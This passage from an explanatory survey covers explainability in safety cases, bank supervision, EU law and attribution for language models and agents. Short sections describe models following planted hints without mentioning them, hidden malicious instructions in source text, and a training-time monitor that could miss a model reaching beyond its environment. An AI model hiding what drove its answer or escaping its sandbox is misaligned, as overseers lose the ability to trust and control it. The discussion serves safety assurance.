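Checking the quality of explanations across a whole system requires a figure that covers many decisions. Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, proposes an "explainability debt" score:

debt = (sampled decisions whose best explanation scores below τ) / (all sampled decisions)

In his example, the threshold τ is 0.75 and the sample is 500 decisions a week. If 60 of them have no explanation that reaches the threshold, the debt is 0.12. The quality score has three weighted parts: how much of the prediction the top eight SHAP features account for (0.5), the agreement between SHAP and LIME on the ranking (0.3), and the week-to-week stability of explanations for similar decisions (0.2). None of these parts directly tests faithfulness, so a system could have no debt and still give false explanations.

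Pathak, an independent researcher, applied the score to a single fraud-detection system. He reports that the debt rose from 0.11 in week 1 to 0.23 in week 52, and that a trend of 0.008 a week made an audit failure predictable six months ahead. But a rise of 0.12 over 51 weeks is only about 0.0024 a week, and the final 0.23 is below the limit of 0.25 that the system supposedly exceeded. The case therefore does not support the claim that the score can forecast a failure.

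## Explanations as evidence in safety assurance, bank supervision and law

A hospital safety officer may have to decide whether someone else's model could harm patients, a bank examiner whether a bank understands and controls its model, and a judge whether a rejected applicant received the information required by law. An explanation may be good evidence for one of these decisions and useless for another. The main American and European rules call for interpretability or explanation in general terms, and none prescribes LIME or SHAP. An organisation therefore has to choose a method and be able to defend its choice.

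### Safety cases and AMLAS

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a broad claim, such as "this sepsis alarm is safe to use on this ward", and divides it into narrower claims until a test result or a document can support each one. A reviewer looks for claims without evidence and for evidence attached to the wrong claim.

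Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York adapted this practice to machine learning in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2021), known as AMLAS. Each of the method's six stages produces part of the argument and the documents that support it. The table applies the stages to a hypothetical alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A high white blood cell count is a common sign of sepsis, but a model that relies heavily on the count could miss patients with sepsis whose count is normal.

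| AMLAS stage | What the team has to show | What an explanation could add |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The hazard analysis covers missed sepsis, and the team knows which part of that risk depends on the model | Little, since there may be no model yet |
| Safety requirements | A measurable limit, such as missing at most 5% of sepsis patients with a normal white cell count | A reason to write a requirement for this group, if an earlier model relied on the count |
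| Data management | The data include enough of these patients, with correct diagnoses | A hint that a column leaks the diagnosis |
| Model learning | The team chose and trained the model with the requirement in mind | Ideas for what to correct before the next training run |
| Verification | The model meets the limit on data that its developers did not use | Possible causes of any failures |
| Deployment | The model still meets the limit on the ward, and staff can respond when it fails | A warning that its inputs or behaviour have changed |

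The claim about patients with a normal count depends mainly on the verification stage. Suppose that the verification team tests the model on n such patients, drawn at random from those the ward would treat, and that it misses none. If the true miss rate were 5% or more, the probability of this result would be at most

(1 − 0.05)ⁿ

If the miss rate were 5%, the probability of no misses in 59 patients would be 0.048, so the team can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. If the model misses one patient, the team needs 93 patients to make the same claim. A reviewer can still question the sample or the diagnoses, but the test directly measures the miss rate.

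Fifty-nine SHAP explanations would not support the claim in the same way. Suppose they show that the retrained model gives more weight to lactate, a blood measurement that often rises in sepsis. The model might use lactate mainly for patients with a high white cell count, whom it already detected before retraining. Its average attribution for lactate would then rise, but it would still miss the same patients.

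Explanations are more useful for challenging a safety case than for completing one. If a heatmap suggests that a model relies on a hospital's tag, and moving the tag changes the diagnosis, that is a counterexample to the claim that the model ignores irrelevant marks. A heatmap that doesn't highlight the tag supports the claim much more weakly, because the heatmap may be unfaithful or the tester may have looked at the wrong images. The formal proofs described earlier can give stronger support, but only for fairly small models.

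A safety case can also include claims about the explanations themselves. If it relies on nurses using explanations to recognize and reject false alarms, the team has to show that the explanations are faithful to the model and that nurses make better decisions with them. These claims need separate evidence, because a nurse may find a false explanation convincing.

Jia, McDermid and colleagues at York reached a similar judgement in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021). They applied explanation methods to a model that advises when to take patients off mechanical ventilation, and included the results in a safety argument. They concluded that the methods are valuable but not enough on their own to assure safety.

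### The proposal for the NHS

Britain's National Health Service requires safety cases for its software. The standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy their products. Both assume that software behaves predictably, and neither defines what form evidence of an AI model's reasoning should take. In *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, Robert Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, proposes to fill this gap without adding documents or changing how organisations comply.

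His framework has five checkpoints, each tied to an existing document:

- **Hazard identification:** summaries of which features the model relies on go into the hazard log, the running record of dangers and the measures against them.
- **Validation and verification:** explanations of individual predictions go into the clinical risk management file.
- **Clinical evaluation:** evidence that clinicians can use the explanations goes into the clinical evaluation report.
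- **Risk control:** a summary of the findings and remaining risks goes into the clinical safety case.
- **Monitoring after release:** records of changes in the explanations go into the surveillance plan and its reports.

Gigiu illustrates the framework with a simulated sepsis model. A SHAP summary shows that the model relies heavily on age and white cell count and little on lactate and breathing rate. The team therefore records a new hazard, which is that the model may miss patients with unusual symptoms. After the team adds data and retrains the model, a second SHAP summary shows a better balance, and LIME explanations match what doctors would expect. The team adds these results to the safety case, and clinicians review contrasting examples on a dashboard.

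The first half of the example uses explanations sensibly, because an unexpected pattern leads the team to a specific danger. The hazard concerns missed patients, but the second half doesn't report how many were missed before or after retraining. The evidence shows only that the attributions changed, and much of the reassurance comes from the same method that raised the concern. Heavy reliance on age may not have been a fault either, as the earlier blood-pressure example showed.

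The framework's own rules would fill this gap. Gigiu treats explanations as "corroborative rather than conclusive" and wants them used alongside tests of performance, bias and safety, not in place of those tests. But he also describes explanations as core safety evidence rather than supplementary material. A safety officer could take this as permission to approve a model whose explanations look right. The safer reading is that an explanation may be a required part of the file, but no safety claim should depend on it alone.

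He gives more specific advice on keeping the evidence usable. Each plot should have a version number and a link to the exact model and data that produced it. The team should report how stable the explanations are and decide in advance how much drift will trigger a review. Clinicians would see simplified explanations, safety officers detailed audit trails, and developers technical diagnostics. The simplified explanations save clinicians time but need their own check, because simplifying a faithful explanation can make it misleading.

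Nobody has yet tested the framework in a working NHS service, as Gigiu acknowledges. He recommends starting with lower-risk uses, such as clinical documentation, before moving to diagnosis or treatment planning.

### Aviation rules and international standards

*Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), sets out a more detailed approach to assurance. Engineers can trace each requirement for conventional aircraft software to the code that implements it, but they cannot do this for a trained neural network, because its behaviour comes from its data. The paper therefore introduces learning assurance, a set of planned checks on the data, the training and the trained model. These are meant to show that the team has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough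 on inputs not used in training. Engineers then have to check the model again in the form that will run on the aircraft, because converting it for different hardware can change its behaviour.

EASA treats explainability separately and distinguishes two groups of users. Engineers, certifying authorities and accident investigators need to know how the model works and to have a record of what it did. Pilots and air traffic controllers need information they can understand in time to act on it. For example, a pilot using a runway-detection system may need to know that the camera image is too poor for a reliable answer. A list of pixel attributions would be of little use during a landing, but an engineer might use one to find out why the system failed.

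The concept paper is guidance and covers systems that assist people or work with them, not fully autonomous ones. In November 2025, EASA turned much of this work into a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, and opened it for public consultation. A further proposal is meant to apply the general provisions to particular areas of aviation. Until EASA adopts final provisions, manufacturers have a good indication of what it will expect but no settled rules.

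The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published separate documents on explainability, the lifecycle and testing. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) describes approaches to explainability and relates them to the aims of different groups throughout a system's life. ISO/IEC 5338 (2023) is the lifecycle standard introduced earlier, and ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (2025) gives an overview of testing AI systems. ISO and IEC publish a technical specification (TS) when a subject is still developing or lacks enough agreement for a full international standard.

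All three documents are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract makes them binding. They give developers and auditors shared terms and processes, but following them does not establish whether a particular explanation is correct. A bank could follow the lifecycle standard closely and still calculate attributions with a value function unsuited to its purpose.

### US bank supervision after SR 11-7

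From 2011, US banks managed the risks of their models under a supervisory letter called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with new guidance. The Federal Reserve issued this guidance as SR 26-2.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers a model's life from the statement of purpose through development and validation to monitoring. It calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get changes made. A model that affects a large portfolio or helps a bank meet a legal requirement deserves closer review than one with little influence.

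Validation under the guidance has three parts. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. Monitoring checks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change. The assessment of conceptual soundness examines the model's design, assumptions and data. For this assessment, reviewers can evaluate the theory underlying some models, but the agencies suggest that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others.

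These two alternatives can give different results. In the earlier example of two banks, one model used job and the other used postcode, but the two models gave each past applicant the same score. Benchmarking and conditional SHAP would therefore show no difference between the models, but marginal SHAP would. A validator who reports only that the bank "used SHAP" has not established whether the model is sound in this respect.

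The guidance says reviewers should examine the quality and extent of the evidence from development. It does not name LIME or SHAP, and it has no separate test for whether an interpretability measure is faithful. But a careful validator could treat explanations as part of that evidence and ask for the value function, the baseline data, the results of repeated runs and a direct test of any surprising attribution.

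Banks often buy models from vendors that keep the code and data secret. Under the guidance, a bank should still understand a vendor's model and monitor its performance. LIME and KernelSHAP can help because they need only the model's outputs, but the vendor has to allow many queries, including some about made-up applicants.

This guidance is not enforceable. The agencies state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. Critics of rigid compliance may welcome the freedom to match the review to the risk, but a bank can also leave its explanations untested without breaching SR 26-2.

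### Generative AI and agents in banks

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks by itself. It covers other AI models, such as a neural network that predicts loan defaults. In a speech on 1 May, Vice Chair Bowman described the guidance as applying narrowly to traditional models and basic AI applications (Federal Reserve, 2026).

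In April, the OCC bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the same guidance and said the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. They do not appear to have issued it by mid-November. The FDIC has issued a separate request, but FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes it as a consultation on how the agency examines banks' information technology.

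The OCC has given its examiners a framework for the systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. It announced the framework in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin dated 4 November. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new name for what it previously called artificial intelligence, so the title does not imply that banks use systems more capable than people. In the framework, the OCC (2026) advises basing controls on the consequences of failure, not on technical sophistication. By this standard, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

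Explainability is one factor in the framework's illustrative risk ratings. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the test is whether someone can trace an output to a rationale that satisfies legal duties, such as telling people why a lender refused them credit. The OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four tiers. That test is more practical than general interpretability because it is tied to a specific purpose and reader. But a fluent rationale from a language model could appear to pass even if it had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

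Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC warns in its framework that validating a system once may not be enough when its outputs vary or when updates and new prompts change its behaviour. An explanation from the original validation may then be out of date too. The OCC also asks whether the people who oversee a system have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. Like SR 26-2, the framework creates no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

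### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US credit law is binding, however, and under it the choice of baseline matters to applicants. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a rejected applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The official commentary requires these reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered. It does not require any one method of selecting them, but it describes two for credit-scoring systems. The lender can compare the applicant with all applicants or with those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark.

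The loan model shows how these comparisons can produce different letters. Take an applicant with no steady job and high debt, who scores 0.2. Half of all applicants have steady jobs and half have low debt, independently of each other. Those just above the pass mark of 0.45 have a steady job and high debt, and score 0.5. A SHAP version of the two comparisons gives these attributions:

| Comparison group | No steady job | High debt | Total |
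|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −0.175 | −0.075 | −0.25 |
| Applicants just above the pass mark | −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |

If the bank compares the applicant with everyone, its letter could list both the job and the debt. If it compares her with people who barely passed, only the job counts against her. Both sets of attributions describe the formula correctly. But if she received the letter that lists both, she might reduce her debt first, which would raise her score to 0.3 and leave her rejected. A reviewer should check what the bank compared her with, as well as whether the SHAP calculation was right.

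### The EU AI Act

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act (2024) apply to high-risk systems. These include many medical devices that contain AI and systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud. Under the Act, the provider is the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. Four of the Act's articles are most relevant to explanation and repeated checking.

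| Article | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 13 | Providers must make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately |
| 14 | Providers must design the system so that people can oversee it, interpret its output correctly and override it |
| 72 | Providers must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life |
| 86 | Deployers must explain certain decisions to the people they affect |

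Article 13 requires instructions that cover, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. A provider could meet this with attributions, counterfactuals or an inherently interpretable model. Article 14 calls for taking available interpretation tools into account and for overseers to remain aware that they may trust the system too much. In the experiments with clinicians, a biased model reduced their accuracy, and heatmaps restored little of what was lost. An interpretation tool can therefore be available without correcting excessive trust, so supplying one is poor evidence that oversight works.

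Article 72 of the final Act, which covers post-market monitoring, comes closest to continuous validation. It requires a provider to use information from deployers and other sources to evaluate whether a high-risk system still meets the requirements for such systems. Attribution drift could be part of this evidence, but the article does not require anyone to monitor explanations. Gigiu's NHS proposal links its monitoring checkpoint to Articles 61 and 62, the relevant article numbers in the draft Act.

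Article 86 gives individuals a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

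A list of attributions would cover only part of this. Suppose the loan model scores an applicant at 0.3 and an officer reviews the case before refusing it. SHAP can divide the model's score among its inputs, but it doesn't show whether the officer could have approved the loan, considered other documents or simply accepted the score. A deployer has to record these facts separately at the time of the decision.

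The EU postponed many of the Act's duties in its 2026 Digital Omnibus. The requirements for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. Articles 13 and 14 take effect for each group on the same dates.

Article 86 appears to have kept its original date of 2 August 2026. The European Commission's proposal for the Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, whereas Articles 72 and 86 are in Chapter IX. It is less clear whether Article 86 will apply to any systems before December 2027, and a court may have to decide. A lender could argue that it will not, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. A rejected applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring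 and that lawmakers did not postpone the right itself.

### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling

The GDPR already gives applicants in the EU a right to information about automated decisions, so they do not have to wait for the AI Act. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

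A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found she was not creditworthy enough. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached this result, and the dispute over its answer went through the Austrian courts. The Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible and easily accessible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her personal data.

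The Court added that a complex mathematical formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step in the calculation. The loan bank therefore could not satisfy the ruling just by sending an applicant its scoring formula, even though the formula describes the model exactly. An inherently interpretable model makes a correct explanation easier to write, but someone still has to write it for a person who may not understand the notation.

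The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, such as the earlier one that the bank would have approved the applicant with low debt if she had had a steady job. SHAP with average data would instead give her −0.225 for the job and 0.075 for low debt. These figures correctly divide the gap between her score and the average, but she could not learn from them that a job would raise her score by 0.5 and reverse the decision.

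For automated decisions under the GDPR, the words "actually applied" also weaken the claim in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that data-protection rights do not typically require a faithful explanation. The earlier surrogate rule about postcode, for example, matched every past decision but would not describe the principles that the bank applied. But the Court did not set a technical test of faithfulness, so a national court would still have to decide how much approximation is acceptable.

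Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy to limit what it disclosed. The Court held that a company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed material to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much she may see. The authority or court can use this material to check a simpler explanation against the real model, which the applicant cannot do while the model remains secret.

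## Explaining large language models and agents

The loan model takes three features and returns one score. A large language model can take thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) and write several paragraphs, and an agent also calls tools and acts on the results. Researchers have adapted LIME and SHAP to these systems, but the user has to decide what counts as a feature, which output to score and what should replace removed text.

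### Turning text into features and a score

Suppose the loan bank adds a language-model assistant that reads an applicant's file and writes "Declined: no steady job". The features could be the file's tokens, words, sentences or whole documents. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses words for film reviews and sentences for questions about Wikipedia articles. Larger units mean fewer features, but a score for a sentence can't show which of its words mattered.

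If the model sorts texts into classes, the method can explain its score for one class. Written text has no such number, so researchers usually keep the original response fixed and calculate how likely the model is to write it:

F(x) = Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

Here x is the input, y_t is token t of the response, and p is the probability the model assigns to that token given the input and the response so far. Suppose the response has two tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8. Their product is 0.72, so F is −0.33. If removing a sentence about the applicant's job lowers the probabilities to 0.3 and 0.1, F falls to −3.51. The drop of 3.18 means the same response is 24 times less likely.

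F depends on the exact wording of the response. If removing that sentence from the file would make the assistant write "Refused" instead, F falls even though the decision is the same. If the response gives its reason twice, the model can predict the second mention from the first, so removing the sentence hardly affects that prediction.

Some methods remove text by deleting it, while others replace it with a mask token or an end-of-sequence token. All of these can produce text unlike what the model normally reads, so the problem of off-distribution inputs returns. Removing one feature at a time takes only one model run per feature, but it can miss the influence of a fact that the file states twice, because the other copy remains.

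### Interactions between words

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" to show why interactions matter in text. Suppose a classifier gives these scores for "positive":

| "never" | "fails" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| masked | masked | 0.5 |
| visible | masked | 0.3 |
| masked | visible | 0.1 |
| visible | visible | 0.9 |

The Shapley values are 0.3 for "never" and 0.1 for "fails". Both are positive, although each word lowers the score when the other is masked. SPEX instead calculates a coefficient for each group of words T:

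c(T) = (1/2ⁿ) · Σ (−1)^|S∩T| · v(S)

The sum covers every set S of visible words, v(S) is the model's output for that set, and |S∩T| is the number of words that S and T share. The coefficients are −0.15 for "never", −0.05 for "fails" and 0.25 for the pair, plus a constant of 0.45. The pair matters most, but Shapley values leave it out completely, because they depend only on groups with an odd number of features:

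φ_i = −2 · Σ c(T) / |T|, over odd-sized groups T that contain i

For "never", this gives −2 × −0.15 = 0.3.

A text with 100 features has about 79 million groups of five or fewer, too many to test individually. SPEX assumes sparsity, meaning that only a few groups have much effect. It chooses its masks with an error-correcting code, which engineers normally use to recover messages from noisy signals. Each influential group leaves a recognisable pattern in the model's outputs. SPEX can handle about 1,000 features, whereas methods that list every group can handle only about 20. But it still needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 features.

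ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs because it uses another regularity. When a group of words has a large effect, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. In two tasks, more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one member from a top-ranked group were also top-ranked. ProxySPEX masks random sets of words, runs the language model on each version and fits a series of decision trees to the outputs, because decision trees are good at learning this pattern. It then calculates the coefficients from the trees and keeps the largest, typically about 200.

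Butler and colleagues measured faithfulness by predicting the model's output for 1,000 new random masks:

R² = 1 − Σ (predicted − actual)² / Σ (actual − average)²

A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX scored on average about 15% to 25% higher than Lasso surrogates without interactions. In the earlier SPEX experiments, SHAP scored below 0, partly because Shapley values give more weight to sets with nearly all or nearly no features visible, which random masks seldom produce.

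R² is also a limited test of ProxySPEX because it is measured on randomly masked texts. A random mask hides about half of the words, so for a 300-word review it almost always hides between 120 and 180. A surrogate could predict the model's output well on these texts but badly when only one word is missing. In a separate test, which is closer to ordinary use, the researchers removed the features that each method ranked as most influential. Removing ProxySPEX's choices changed the output more than removing the Lasso's.

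Interactions can also suggest why a model makes a mistake. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the two mentions of "trolley" the most negative scores. SPEX found a negative interaction among both mentions of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model had overfitted to the familiar puzzle. A developer could test this by replacing the trolley with another vehicle.

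SPEX's interactions also matched sentences that people had marked as necessary for answering questions. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that these annotations list sentences individually, while SPEX returns combinations. The measure of agreement also ignores combinations, since a single marked sentence gets a full score even if the answer requires three together.

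### Tracing an answer to its sources

A reader who wants to check an answer may need only the passages behind it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sources that cause a model to make a statement from sources that support the statement. If the assistant misreads a payslip and writes "no steady job", the payslip caused the statement but does not support it. A model can also answer from what it learned in training, so a passage may support an answer without having influenced it.

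ContextCite tries to find the parts of the input that caused a model's response. Like LIME, it removes random parts of the input and fits a sparse linear surrogate, in this case to the probability of the original response. In one example it needed 32 model runs for 98 sentences, because few of the sentences affected the answer. When researchers hid malicious instructions in the source text, ContextCite ranked those instructions first more than 95% of the time.

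*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, which greatly reduces the computation needed for each explanation. AT2 uses the model's attention weights and learns how much to rely on each attention head (a part of the network that draws information from earlier tokens). Training takes about 64,000 model runs. After that, an explanation takes less than half the time of one run and is about as faithful as one from a ContextCite-style surrogate that uses many runs. Compared with a method that uses 32 runs per explanation, AT2 requires less total computation, including training, after about 2,000 explanations.

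Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, divide the change in F among the tokens. DeltaTrace runs the model once on the original text and once with an end-of-sequence token in place of every token to be explained, while the response stays the same. It then works backwards through the network. Where a gradient would use the slope at a single point, DeltaTrace uses the slope between the two runs. If the network multiplies a by b, the change in the product is

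Δ(a·b) = b̄ · Δa + ā · Δb

where ā and b̄ are averages of the values in the two runs. Applied to the loan formula with the all-zero baseline, this rule splits the interaction of 0.2 equally and gives 0.4 to the job and 0.2 to low debt, as SHAP does.

The token scores add up to the total change in F, so a user can sum them to score a sentence or passage. Negative scores mark text that made the response less likely. As with Deep SHAP, the scores can depend on the order in which the network multiplies its inputs.

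Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on 1,243 examples with the language model Qwen3-8B. DeltaTrace had the best deletion score (lower is better) on 10 of 13 tasks. On mathematics problems it scored 0.232, compared with 0.349 for FlashTrace, a recent competing method. The deletion test used the same replacement token as DeltaTrace, which may have given it an advantage.

For 48 questions that required combining facts, the researchers also checked whether each method's top-ranked sentences, up to 30% of the text, included every fact that people had marked as necessary. DeltaTrace succeeded on 41 questions, FlashTrace on 36 and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation on 42. Because the annotations identify sentences that support the answer, a method could correctly identify what influenced the model and still score lower. All the methods performed poorly when a question asked for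 eight separate items. The top tenth of DeltaTrace's tokens contained only 14% of the relevant text, the highest figure among the seven methods.

| Method | How it removes text | Model runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| SPEX | Mask token | About 20,000 for 100 features |
| ProxySPEX | Mask token | About a tenth as many as SPEX |
| ContextCite | Deletion | 32 to 256 in tests |
| AT2 | Blocked attention, during training only | Less than half, after about 64,000 in training |
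| DeltaTrace | End-of-sequence token | Two forward runs and one backward pass |

SPEX, ProxySPEX and ContextCite need only the model's outputs, including probabilities. AT2 and DeltaTrace need access to the model's internals, so a bank could not use them on a model whose vendor does not give that access.

### Explaining a chain of steps

An agent's final message often depends on its own earlier messages, which summarise information from a user or a tool. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline agent that told a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". The claim depended on the customer's health reason for cancelling and on an insurance entry in a booking record, which the agent had found with the customer's ID. An ordinary attribution method gave its highest score to a message that confirmed the cancellation but did not mention insurance.

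Tang and colleagues call this "provenance collapse". The agent had already combined the health reason and the insurance entry in an intermediate message, so it had little need to refer to them separately again. A method that traces back only once finds recent messages but misses the sources of their information.

Tokengeist therefore repeats the attribution. It scores the sentences before the claim, gives each message the score of its highest-scoring sentence and selects the top three messages. If a selected message came from the user, that branch ends. If the message came from a tool, Tokengeist moves to the agent's request for that result. If the agent wrote the message, Tokengeist repeats the process from there. This produces a graph of the route from the original information to the claim.

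The researchers tested this on 3,970 claims in 685 conversations. Looking back once recovered between 11% and 38% of the original sources, depending on the model and method, while Tokengeist recovered between 82% and 94%. Tokengeist also improved a measure that penalises false links, which matters because a method could recover more sources just by selecting more messages. Its default limit is eight steps, but the longest route in the benchmark has 17.

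Language models produced most of the answer key. Three of the researchers reviewed an early version for 100 claims, and people decided the 1.1% of cases in which no two models agreed well enough. The key may therefore still contain errors that the models shared.

In part of the benchmark, open models analysed conversations produced by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The method can therefore be used when an agent's model is secret, but it cannot establish what influenced GPT-4.1. The trace identifies messages that contain the information needed for a claim, which is closer to finding support for the claim than to finding what caused it.

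Attribution also misses actions that the agent should have taken but did not. Suppose an agent processing a loan application mistypes an ID, opens the wrong person's file and refuses the loan based on an accurate summary of that file. Attribution could trace the refusal back to the mistyped ID, but it would miss the agent's failure to compare the name in the file with the name on the application, because a skipped check leaves no tokens to score.

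To find out what the check would have changed, an engineer has to add it and run the agent again. The agent might then open another file, call different tools and write a different letter, none of which appears in the original record. The engineer has to use a copy of the bank's systems, so that the agent cannot send real letters, and run the agent several times if its behaviour varies.

### The model's own written reasoning

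Language models can also write explanations of their own answers, which Afroogh and colleagues call self-explanations. These are easy to read and, unlike token scores, can describe a plan or a rejected alternative. But Kang and colleagues point out that such an explanation is another output of the model and has the same limitations as the answer.

A bank can test an AI assistant's explanation of a decision by changing one fact about the applicant. If the decision changes with the applicant's postcode but the assistant always gives the applicant's job as the reason, the explanation omits a factor that affected the decision. Experiments that plant a hint in a question have shown that models can follow the hint without mentioning it. A monitor that relies on written reasoning can therefore miss problems the reasoning omits.

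Some models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry also used AT2 to score how much each part of this reasoning influenced the final answer, and tested it on a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. A high score is evidence that the answer depended on a sentence, but it doesn't show that the sentence is true or that it describes how the model reached its answer. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) adds that existing attribution methods only partly capture how evidence from images and text passes through intermediate reasoning.

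### Looking inside the model

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a network's neurons, layers and attention heads work together to produce its outputs. For example, an attribution method might show that an assistant's answer depends on a sentence about employment. Researchers using mechanistic methods would try to find the components that detect this information and pass it on to the answer.

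Butler and colleagues connected the two approaches by treating attention heads as features. They switched off different sets of heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about US history. The model stayed more accurate when they used ProxySPEX to choose which heads to remove than when they used a Lasso surrogate. Interactions between heads in the same layer were more important in deeper layers. The method identifies heads that matter in combination but does not explain what each one computes.

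Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a language model's internal activity into patterns, many of which people can recognise as concepts. The label a person gives a pattern is a hypothesis, which researchers can test by strengthening or suppressing the pattern and checking whether the model's output changes as expected.

### Evidence for a safety case

The developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) may need a safety case before training as well as before release, because a model can run code and use tools during training. One claim might be that the model will not access systems outside the training environment. Tests of that environment's barriers support this claim directly, while explanations can help the developer investigate a suspicious run.

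Suppose a monitor checks every training run, and staff review a random sample of 300 runs that it did not flag. If they find no violations, the same calculation as for the sepsis alarm lets them claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of unflagged runs contain one. Across a million unflagged runs, almost 10,000 could still contain violations. The safety case therefore needs barriers that work even when the monitor misses a violation.

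If the monitor flags a run, attribution may trace the model's action to an instruction on a web page. Staff can then remove the instruction and repeat the run in isolation. If the model still tries to reach outside systems, the instruction was not the only cause. Training keeps changing the model, so staff have to repeat the tests on later versions.

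## Proposals to replace post-hoc explanation

Some critics would abandon post-hoc explanation because they consider it unreliable. Rudin would replace black boxes in high-stakes decisions with inherently interpretable models. Afroogh and colleagues, more than forty researchers in all, proposed in February 2026 that experts verify a black box's outputs and that developers stop trying to explain it to end users. They define end users as people who use a system but are not AI developers, including doctors and loan officers.

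### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Rudin starts from the dilemma described earlier, that an explanation is either wrong somewhere or makes the black box unnecessary. She adds that even a correct explanation can leave out too much. In her example, heatmaps for a photograph of a dog look almost the same whether they explain the label "Siberian husky" or the label "transverse flute". The heatmaps show which part of the picture mattered but not how the network used it.

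She also describes problems with black-box models in daily use. Judges have to combine a risk score with facts the model never received. COMPAS, for instance, ignores how serious the current crime is, and many judges may not know this. COMPAS also needs more than 130 factors, so if staff mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of surveys contain at least one error. An engineer looking for a fault has to check both the black box and the model that explains it.

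The problems with COMPAS have more to do with secrecy and complexity than with post-hoc explanation. A vendor could publish the list of inputs to a black box, and a readable formula with 130 inputs would be just as prone to typing errors. Rudin thinks COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner disclosed it.

These drawbacks might be acceptable if black boxes predicted much better. Rudin denies that they usually do on structured data, and argues that many fields are likely to have a good interpretable model. She calls the set of models whose accuracy is close to the best the Rashomon set. Many quite different models often fit a finite dataset about equally well, and if the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple one. This argument is probabilistic, so it cannot establish that a simple model exists for a particular task.

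Someone also has to find the simple model. One method is to look for the model f that minimises

(1/n) · (number of training records that f gets wrong) + λ · size(f)

Here n is the number of records and size(f) can be the number of rules in the model. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to correct the model's predictions for at least 1% of the records to be included. For the loan decisions, the single rule "approve anyone with a steady job" makes no errors, so the search would not add rules about debt or postcode.

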